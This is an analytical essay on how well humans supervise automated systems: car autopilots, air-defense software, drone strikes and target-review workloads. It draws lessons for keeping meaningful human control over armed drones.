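Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. In March 2026 NHTSA expanded an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars, after nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the software detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras and whether it warns the driver. As at Tempe,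 the software can warn the driver only of problems it has detected.

NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws and why Tesla filed some crash reports months late, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026).

The crashes have continued. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed California freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on partly redacted filings to NHTSA. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) also reported redactions in the records of a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school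 board member. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. Without the redacted details, outsiders can't tell whether the software caused a crash, whether it warned the driver or whether the driver was looking.

Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and killed a young woman. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a driver with manslaughter after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. Newsday reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car.

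### Checking hands and eyes

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring their hands or their gaze. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect whether somebody is holding it, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A camera can detect that the driver is looking down or has closed their eyes, unless something covers the lens.

Ford's BlueCruise relies on such a camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In February and March 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. The NTSB investigated both crashes. NHTSA reported in 2025 that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected when the car was traveling at 62 miles per hour or more, to avoid false alarms. Like Uber, Ford had suppressed a response that would often be wrong and left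 the driver to handle the rare cases that required it. A camera that checks whether drivers are facing the road can't ensure that they understand how much the system has left to them.

Drivers may also fail to intervene in time when they are looking at the hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people drive highly reliable automated cars on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it, even though the experimenters had explained the system's limits. These drivers evidently expected the car to steer around the object and realized too late that it wouldn't.

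This result is perhaps the most worrying one for drones, because an eye tracker at a drone control station would have rated those 21 people as attentive. The test track was artificial, and some participants may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them hit anything dangerous. Still, 55 of the 76 avoided the object, and gaze monitoring can at least catch the worst lapses. A camera that alerts drivers when they look away for a few seconds would have caught Vasquez repeatedly before the crash. Uber installed one afterward but also restored the second operator, so nobody can tell from its experience how much each change helped.

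Companies can also monitor drivers less strictly as the software improves. When Tesla began releasing a new version of FSD in November 2026, it claimed that drivers would need to make critical interventions 25 times less often. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which also list less strict driver monitoring in the settings for faster driving. If the claim is right, a driver who used to intervene once a month would now do so about once every two years, and rarer failures are easier to miss.

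### Where drones differ from cars

The driver of an automated car and a drone operator both have to watch a machine that rarely fails and act within seconds when it does. The crashes are therefore good evidence that people supervising such machines stop watching, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a trained drone crew would do so.

Vasquez's case suggests that supervisors need to be checked as well as trained. Soldiers are usually expected to do better than Tesla's customers because of their training. Tesla's customers have almost none, while military operators learn procedures, work under orders and can lose their jobs for watching television. Vasquez could also have lost her job, and she had practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies of pedestrians.

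Drivers also have a strong reason to pay attention, because a crash can kill them. Many look away anyway, which is a bad sign for remote supervision. A Reaper operator thousands of miles away faces no danger from a mistaken strike. An FPV pilot near the front is in danger, but mostly from enemy drones, which draw attention away from the target.

People see much better through a windshield than through a drone's camera, and the Tempe crash gives a rough measure of the difference. Investigators who visited the road at night found that streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for the driver to see her. On the SUV's forward video, she appears only about 2 seconds before impact. A remote supervisor watching that video would have had roughly 0.9 seconds to notice her, decide and brake before the last abort point, even with no radio delay. Drone cameras may be better than the one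 in the SUV, and some detect heat, but few operators can look around as freely as a driver.

Other road users generally want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy wants the drone to fail. The enemy may use decoys, hide vehicles among civilian ones or jam the link when a supervisor is needed. Streets and signs also mostly stay the same from one day to the next, but software that worked last month may fail once the enemy has changed its camouflage, so an army's past experience with it can quickly become unreliable.

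Drones that need approval to fire have one advantage over automated cars, because they do not fire if the operator does nothing, whereas a car keeps moving. A munition that is already diving has lost that advantage. A car can usually brake to a halt, although stopping has risks too. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

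### Driverless taxis

If people supervise automation poorly, removing them might be safer. The best evidence for this comes from driverless taxis, which Waymo operates in several American cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

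The researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are rare enough that the 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error. But the difference is large, and the mileage is far greater than in any test of an armed drone. Uber could leave hard braking to Vasquez, but a driverless taxi company has to make its software handle emergencies.

The study compares Waymo's taxis with people driving ordinary cars, not with the same taxis under supervision. It therefore can't show that a supervisor would have made the taxis more dangerous, only that software can become good enough to drive without a supervisor under certain conditions.

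Tesla's newer Cybercab service, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, gives less reason for confidence. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a passenger can't easily intervene. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report based on NHTSA data, counts eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars at less than 5 miles per hour and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with supervising drivers, including one traveling at 53 miles per hour. These figures don't show whether removing the driver makes the car safer, because the supervised cars also used highways and the report gives no mileage for either group.

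According to CBT News, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses, most of which happened after a software fix meant to prevent them. A human driver might have corrected such an error immediately. Without one, the correction depended on outsiders noticing a pattern and the company repairing every car.

That process works on city streets because a taxi company can choose a limited area, map it in detail and keep its cars off the road in bad weather. A taxi that can't handle a situation can generally stop and wait for advice from staff. Police, passengers and other drivers report mistakes, and a collision is easy to recognize as one. Once its cars have driven enough miles, the company can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

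An army attacking a defended city can rarely choose its conditions in this way, and it has no comparable supply of ordinary trips for testing its software. It also has trouble counting errors, because someone must find out after each strike who died and whether they were lawful targets. The findings on the Zaporizhzhia strike appeared seven weeks later, even though the examiners, unlike the army that launched the drone, could collect the wreckage because their side controlled the city.

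## Crews that did not correct a mistaken target

Armed forces investigate some of their mistaken attacks in detail, usually because the attack hit their own side or because reporters had already found the victims. Four cases have enough evidence to compare what the equipment showed with what the crew believed. Two involve air-defense systems, whose software classifies aircraft and missiles much as targeting software classifies vehicles. In the other two, people watched drone video for hours, and no software proposed the target.

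| Case | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time available | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Two allied jets, labeled as missiles | Enemy missiles were coming | About a minute for the first jet | 3 |
| USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 1988 | An aircraft climbing | An Iranian fighter was descending toward the ship | Less than seven minutes | 290 |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010 | Three vehicles carrying men and possibly children | Taliban fighters were preparing to attack | More than three hours | 15 to 23 |
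| Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | A man driving a white car and, near the end, a child | A bomber was preparing to attack the airport | About eight hours | 10 |

The crews with hours to spare did no better than those with minutes, so a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is a U.S. Army system that detects aircraft and ballistic missiles by radar and shoots them down. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. In the third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

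The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for one heading straight at them. They sent an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so.

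The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The jet might still have answered on an older, unencrypted channel, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider airspace picture. FlightGlobal adds that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before.

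The software already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation, so they probably counted the same evidence twice.

The crew could have prevented the deaths by waiting. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also criticized the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq had. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

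Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for its position. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident that it was a missile, and the command center ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles.

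The more independent the second report was of the first, the more it should have counted. Suppose each battery has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a given jet for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same jet only once in 10,000 times. But two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake for the same reason, and then the second report adds almost no evidence. Central Command's public summary doesn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, so outsiders can't tell how independent the two reports were.

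Patriot can launch missiles by itself while a person watches, or, in its semi-automatic mode, wait for a person to approve the launch. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved the attack without correcting the wrongly identified track.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces these approvals to decisions others made years before. Hawley, a researcher at the Army's own laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of air-defense training. A series of tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers didn't fully correct the problem, and information about it never reached training or procedures, so crews could hardly allow for it.

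The Army's board of inquiry criticized the crews' training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly aircraft had weakened. Hawley warns against putting much blame on the operators, who in one sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

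The drills also gave crews little feel for how rare real missiles would be. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board describes as more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. U.S. Patriot units made 11 engagements in all, and two of them hit allied jets. That was only about one fatal error per 20,000 sorties, but because enemy missiles were so rare, it meant that 18 percent of engagements were mistakes.

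The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The nine Iraqi missiles caused no damage or deaths. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### USS Vincennes

The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake on July 3, 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing after takeoff, but the crew told their captain that an Iranian fighter was descending toward the ship.

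The crew of the Vincennes had some reason to fear an attack. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and Kahn and colleagues note that there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. It was in the air for only about seven minutes, and the captain had less time than that to decide.

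Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, traced the mistake to an early report that the aircraft was sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recorded data contained no such code from the airliner. Once the crew believed the report, some of them seem to have interpreted later information, including the altitude, to fit it. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment". Someone warned the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged the warning, but the reports of a descending fighter continued. The aircraft's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings also seemed to confirm the threat.

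Aegis gave the Vincennes crew correct data, so automation bias doesn't explain their mistake. If they had trusted the altitude reading over their own expectations, the passengers would probably have lived. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat the case as a bias against automation, but that goes slightly further than the evidence. Nobody on the ship is known to have seen a climbing altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong, and the crew apparently thought the data supported their expectations.

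Better design might have helped. Aegis showed the altitude as a number on a small separate display and didn't indicate whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. Aegis also left the sailors to identify the aircraft. The recordings show a steady climb and a transponder code of a type that airliners use and military aircraft can also use, which doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. A sailor who compared two altitude readings aloud could have undermined the crew's belief that a fighter was attacking.

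### Similar automation in the Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis can both identify targets automatically or leave identification to the crew. Both can also wait for a person to fire, or launch missiles on their own unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and the Navy used these options.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default, under guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people, even with automatic modes available |
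| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the software's classification | Several qualified sailors take part |
| Attitude to the equipment | Trust it without question | Expect that parts of it may fail |
| Mistake | Crews followed a wrong label | A crew misreported correct data |

The Army preferred this because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might well be malfunctioning. It advised them to get as many units as possible to look at an aircraft that didn't reply, but if time was short, they had to assume it was an enemy. Under that rule, the Tornado with the dead transponder would have been in as much danger from a Navy crew as it was from the Army's.

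The comparison is good evidence that two organizations can develop very different habits in using similar machines. It is weaker evidence that those habits caused the accidents, because it draws on a few incidents 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats.

A more recent Navy accident doesn't fit the contrast. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet.

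The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the Navy. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that sailors on the Gettysburg also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Navy investigators blamed, among other things, a false belief that the ship's data link and its system for identifying friendly aircraft were working, when both had been failing for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that the identification system was down. The crew trusted the equipment even though the Navy had taught its sailors to expect such failures.

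People had less excuse for not correcting the mistake once the first missile was in the air. An airman called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the officer running the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or didn't hear other calls to cease fire. A senior officer told reporters that the cruiser had lacked "forceful backup", meaning subordinates didn't press their concerns hard enough.

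Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him, and that his team had been unable to help him regain an accurate picture of what was happening. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the strike group, so its crew had little practice resolving such confusion with the carrier.

### The Uruzgan convoy

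The drone crew in the Uruzgan case had more than three hours to examine the target, which no software had recommended. Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a U.S. special forces team and Afghan troops were operating near a village in Uruzgan province when an American gunship spotted vehicles a few miles away. Intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering. A Predator drone, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, began following the vehicles, which became a convoy of three.

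The information was divided among people in three places. The Predator's crew watched the drone's video from an Air Force base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew written messages. The special forces captain who would decide whether to attack was on the ground in Afghanistan. He could not see the video and depended on what others told him by radio.

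Early in the mission, the screeners reported at least one child near the vehicles. According to the transcript of their conversation, crew members disputed this and complained that the screeners were quicker to call out children than rifles. About two hours later, the crew told the ground team that the screeners had counted 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. The team's air controller asked whether that meant toddlers or teenagers. The crew answered that they looked more like teenagers, and the controller replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

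The doubt reached the ground team, but in a weaker form. The description had changed from a child to a teenager, and then to a potential fighter. No step in the exchange was a lie, and each may have sounded sensible to people who expected an attack.

Army helicopters then fired missiles at the convoy. The Predator never fired, but its crew's reports had led the captain to treat the vehicles as a threat. The passengers were civilians, including women and small children. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23. The helicopter crews stopped shooting when they noticed brightly colored clothing, a sign that women were at the scene.

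Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. He found that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also criticized two command posts for failing to give the captain the analysis he needed. By the time of the strike, the convoy was about 12 kilometers from the American troops and driving away from them.

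Because of that distance, the captain did not need to hurry. He could have waited, or asked for soldiers to stop and search the vehicles. He needed to hear plainly that the screeners had seen children and that the convoy was leaving. A live video feed might have helped him, although the people who had one had persuaded themselves that the passengers were fighters.

### A white Toyota in Kabul

Eleven years later, an American strike team in Kabul made a similar mistake with better drones. On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber at the city's airport killed 13 U.S. service members and about 170 Afghans during the American withdrawal. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. On August 29, drone operators noticed a white Corolla at a building they linked to Islamic State, and they followed the car for about eight hours.

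The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. He gave colleagues lifts, ran errands and loaded containers of water into the car. The people watching thought he was loading explosives. A missile from a Reaper hit the car in the courtyard of his home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the main inquiry and found no violation of the law. He attributed the strike to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the white Corolla matched the intelligence report, but this was weak evidence because it is one of the most common cars in Kabul. Once the team had settled on this car, though, hours of ordinary errands seemed to strengthen the case.

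The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said stressed that the child was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for one. The earlier worked example allows 11 seconds for an entire correction, so the team had enough time but didn't notice the child.

Another warning may have come too late. CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that seconds before the missile hit, the CIA warned that civilians, possibly including children, were in the area. If that is right, someone outside the strike team saw the danger, but the missile was already in flight, and a crowded neighborhood has few empty places where a crew could divert it.

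The two drone cases failed at different points. In Uruzgan, doubt about the target arose hours before the strike but weakened as people passed it on. In Kabul, the published findings don't identify anyone who gave a warning before the launch. A better channel between analysts and the decision-maker would have helped more in Uruzgan than in Kabul, where somebody first had to question whether the car was the right one.

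### Trust, expectation and unheard doubt

People in these cases failed to correct mistakes in three ways. The Patriot crews relied on a wrong label. The Vincennes crew and the Kabul team interpreted the evidence to fit what they already believed. In Uruzgan and on the Gettysburg, some people had information that should have stopped the attack, but the person with authority didn't get it clearly or in time. Most of the accidents involved more than one of these failures. For example, the operators who shot down the F/A-18 trusted their equipment and then each other's reports.

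A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Teaching operators to be skeptical of software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped in Uruzgan, where software had made no recommendation. On the Vincennes, it could have given the crew another reason to disregard the altitude reading. The experiments on automation bias explain only the Tornado case well, because their participants usually worked alone and made the final decision themselves.

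*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) proposes three conditions for real human control, based on a study of air-defense systems. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice. The paper adds that operators need a way to abort. The Patriot crews met none of the three conditions very well, since they didn't know about the misclassification problem, had a poor view of the airspace and had learned not to question the system.

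These conditions fit a single operator at a console better than a chain of people. The screeners in Florida scrutinized the video and saw a child, and the captain in Afghanistan had the power to refuse the strike, but control broke down between them. A fourth condition would be that anyone who sees a reason to stop can tell the person deciding before the last abort point, without the warning being weakened along the way.

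Even that would not catch an error that everyone shares. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No software was involved, and nobody on his team appears to have disagreed. As with the two Patriot batteries, agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy in the same place.

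Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because he believes machines can't judge intent in the chaos of close combat. His experience supports the first point better than the second, since it is an example of human judgment failing.

### The mistakes that people did correct

Accident files make human control look worse than it is, because inquiries normally follow attacks that went ahead. When an analyst spots a child and the crew holds fire, there is no death to investigate, and the record may be a single line in a log. The four cases were chosen because people failed to prevent a wrongful attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often people do prevent one.

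Investigations of mistaken attacks do not show how often crews correct errors. Suppose one group of crews faces 100 mistaken targets and stops 95 of the attacks, while another faces 5 and stops none. Each group carries out 5 mistaken attacks. If investigators examine 4 from each group, they will have the same number of cases, although the first group caught 95 percent of the errors and the second caught none. Patriot's 18 percent figure has the same limitation because it is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, which excludes every jet that the software mislabeled but a crew spared.

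Some of the same inquiries contain signs of successful corrections. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times, which gives no reason. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan recognized a sign that women were present and stopped firing, too late for many of the passengers but perhaps not for all. The best-known correction of this kind came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public learned of his decision only in the 1990s.

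The files are also biased in the other direction, because an air force notices when it loses a jet but may never learn that the men in a truck it destroyed were farmers. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called it "righteous". The military admitted its mistake after reporters had visited the family, identified Ahmadi and traced his movements that day. Few strikes in remote areas get such attention. The files therefore leave out both successful corrections and undiscovered failures, and nobody knows which group is larger.

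Better records of canceled strikes would only partly solve this problem. A crew that holds fire because of a doubt often never learns whether it was justified. The man they spared may have been a mechanic, or he may have driven on and launched a rocket. Counting every canceled strike as a life saved would overstate how well human control works about as much as the accident files understate it.

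## Too many targets or drones for the people reviewing them

The people who watched the Uruzgan convoy and the white Corolla had hours to study one target. Someone reviewing targets recommended by software may get dozens an hour, and a drone operator may have to supervise several aircraft at once. Each decision can still look manageable, since half a minute is enough to look at one clear picture of a truck. But when more targets are always waiting, reviewers start to skip the slow checks that seldom find anything.

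### Staffing the review

Suppose targeting software recommends 120 targets an hour and a proper review takes 90 seconds. Each hour then brings three hours of review, enough to keep three reviewers working without pause, which nobody can do for long. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an MIT study for Boeing, cites earlier research that puts the limit at about 70 percent of an operator's time. Four reviewers would each be busy 75 percent of the time, so the unit needs five.

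Even three tireless reviewers would fall behind, because recommendations don't arrive evenly. When a drone passes over a depot, the software may mark fifteen trucks within a minute. Reviewers who were idle just before that couldn't have used the time to review trucks that hadn't been marked yet.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | No limit, as the backlog grows by 80 an hour |
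| 2 | 100% | No limit, as the backlog grows by 40 an hour |
| 3 | 100% | No limit, though the backlog grows slowly |
| 4 | 75% | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 11 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 3 seconds |

The waits come from the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing. If *c* is the number of reviewers and *a* is the number who could just keep up if they worked without pause (here 3), the average wait is the chance that all reviewers are busy multiplied by 90/(*c* − *a*) seconds. With five reviewers, that chance is about 24 percent. The formula assumes that recommendations arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. The waits matter when targets move, because a truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers more than 700 meters in 46 seconds.

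Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock takes 15 people on eight-hour shifts, or about 21 if everyone gets two days off a week. If only one reviewer is on duty, that person has 30 seconds for each recommendation. Suppose a full review takes 90 seconds: 20 to look at the marked object, 30 to look for people near it, and 40 to check how old the intelligence is and whether other sources agree. In 30 seconds, the reviewer can inspect the object and spend 10 seconds looking for people nearby, but has no time for the last check, the only one likely to catch outdated information.

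The unit's records may not show the difference between hurried and careful review. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per target logs a decision for every one and has no backlog, while a careful colleague working alone would fall 80 targets further behind each hour. A commander who judges reviewers by the length of the queue will prefer the hurried one. That reviewer probably catches about as few errors as the deferential reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations.

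The same arithmetic applies to Ukraine's Avengers platform. Its maximum of 12,000 enemy assets a week averages about 71 an hour, day and night. If each review takes 90 seconds, three people on duty can keep up while staying under 70 percent busy, but if each takes ten minutes, staying under that level requires about 17. The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts will approve recommendations they can't meaningfully re-evaluate. The concern is reasonable, but the weekly total alone can't confirm it, because the workload also depends on how many people share the reviews and what they have to check.

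### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of drones or robots that one person can supervise the fan-out. The basic formula, which comes from work on ground robots, is

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a drone can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to restore that performance. If a drone can be left for 6 minutes and each intervention takes 2, the operator can attend to three others while the first works alone. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can manage, is therefore 4.

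An operator with four such drones would get no rest, because four 2-minute interventions fill the 8-minute cycle. Under the 70 percent limit, the operator could supervise only two.

The formula also assumes that no drone ever has to wait. In practice, two drones may need help at the same moment, and people can solve only one demanding problem at a time. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan therefore add both delays to the interaction time:

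*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait from lost awareness) + 1*

The fan-out in the example drops from 4 to 3 if the two waits together average 1 minute, and to 2 if they average 4 minutes. The second case is plausible because total waiting can be many times the interaction time.

The MIT team measured these waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, while the operators changed routes and targets when plans changed, answered messages and, with the less automated versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person trained for at least an hour and a half, then completed two 30-minute sessions, each with 19 targets. One session had few changes of plan and the other had many.

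Lost awareness caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, while queues caused only 5 and 11 percent. Faster controls would therefore have had a limited effect, because the operators were mostly slow to realize that a drone needed their attention. The study concludes that these delays put an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

The most automated version acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. It produced the shortest waits and the best results on several measures, but its drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Still, one would expect more of these mistakes when the only safeguard is a veto and the operator is busy with other tasks.

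A display meant to help with overload did the most harm. It predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, but operators responded by trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

An earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues, which the MIT study reviews, varied how long operators of four drones had to override the software. Having less time raised their workload and worsened their performance. When the software announced an action, many operators consistently did it themselves before the software could, which suggests that they either weren't evaluating the proposal or didn't trust the software to carry it out.

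Fan-out can falsely reassure commanders because it is based on how often a drone needs help. In another experiment that the study cites, Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, which need no help to stay in the air. Better autopilots raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time, but a drone that flies perfectly toward the wrong truck doesn't trigger a request for help. For preventing wrongful deaths, the relevant neglect time is how long the operator can look away before it is too late to abort a mistaken strike.

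In the earlier example, a diving munition is 15 seconds from impact. The operator needs 8 seconds to correct it, and the link and the turn take 3 more. If two munitions begin that dive together, each toward a pedestrian, the operator can save the first pedestrian after 11 seconds. The second correction would finish after 19 seconds (8 + 8 + 3), 4 seconds too late, even if the operator made no mistakes and never paused. The operator in the Swarm Forge demonstration, who had three targets, could face the same problem.

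### Too little work

People pay attention best under a moderate workload, so giving the operator only one drone and hardly anything to do doesn't solve the problem. Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the MIT study, tested low workloads with three colleagues in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Volunteers supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and were required to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

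On average, the volunteers were distracted for almost half of the session. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, apparently because he kept returning to the screen. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

The result is more reassuring for search and surveillance than for strikes, because regular glances work when a problem can wait for the next glance, but not when a mistake becomes visible 8 seconds before impact. The runner-up was distracted for about as much of the time as Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator in Tempe.

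Armed drone crews can have too little to do and too much to do in the same shift. They may watch an empty road for six hours, then have only a few minutes to identify a vehicle, talk to a ground commander and check for civilians. The average workload for that shift would look comfortable, hiding both the idle hours and the rush.

### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried target review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, according to people who used it. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems.

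The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described approving dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each and contributing nothing beyond the approval. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have few women. The officers also said the army had examined a sample of several hundred targets and found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

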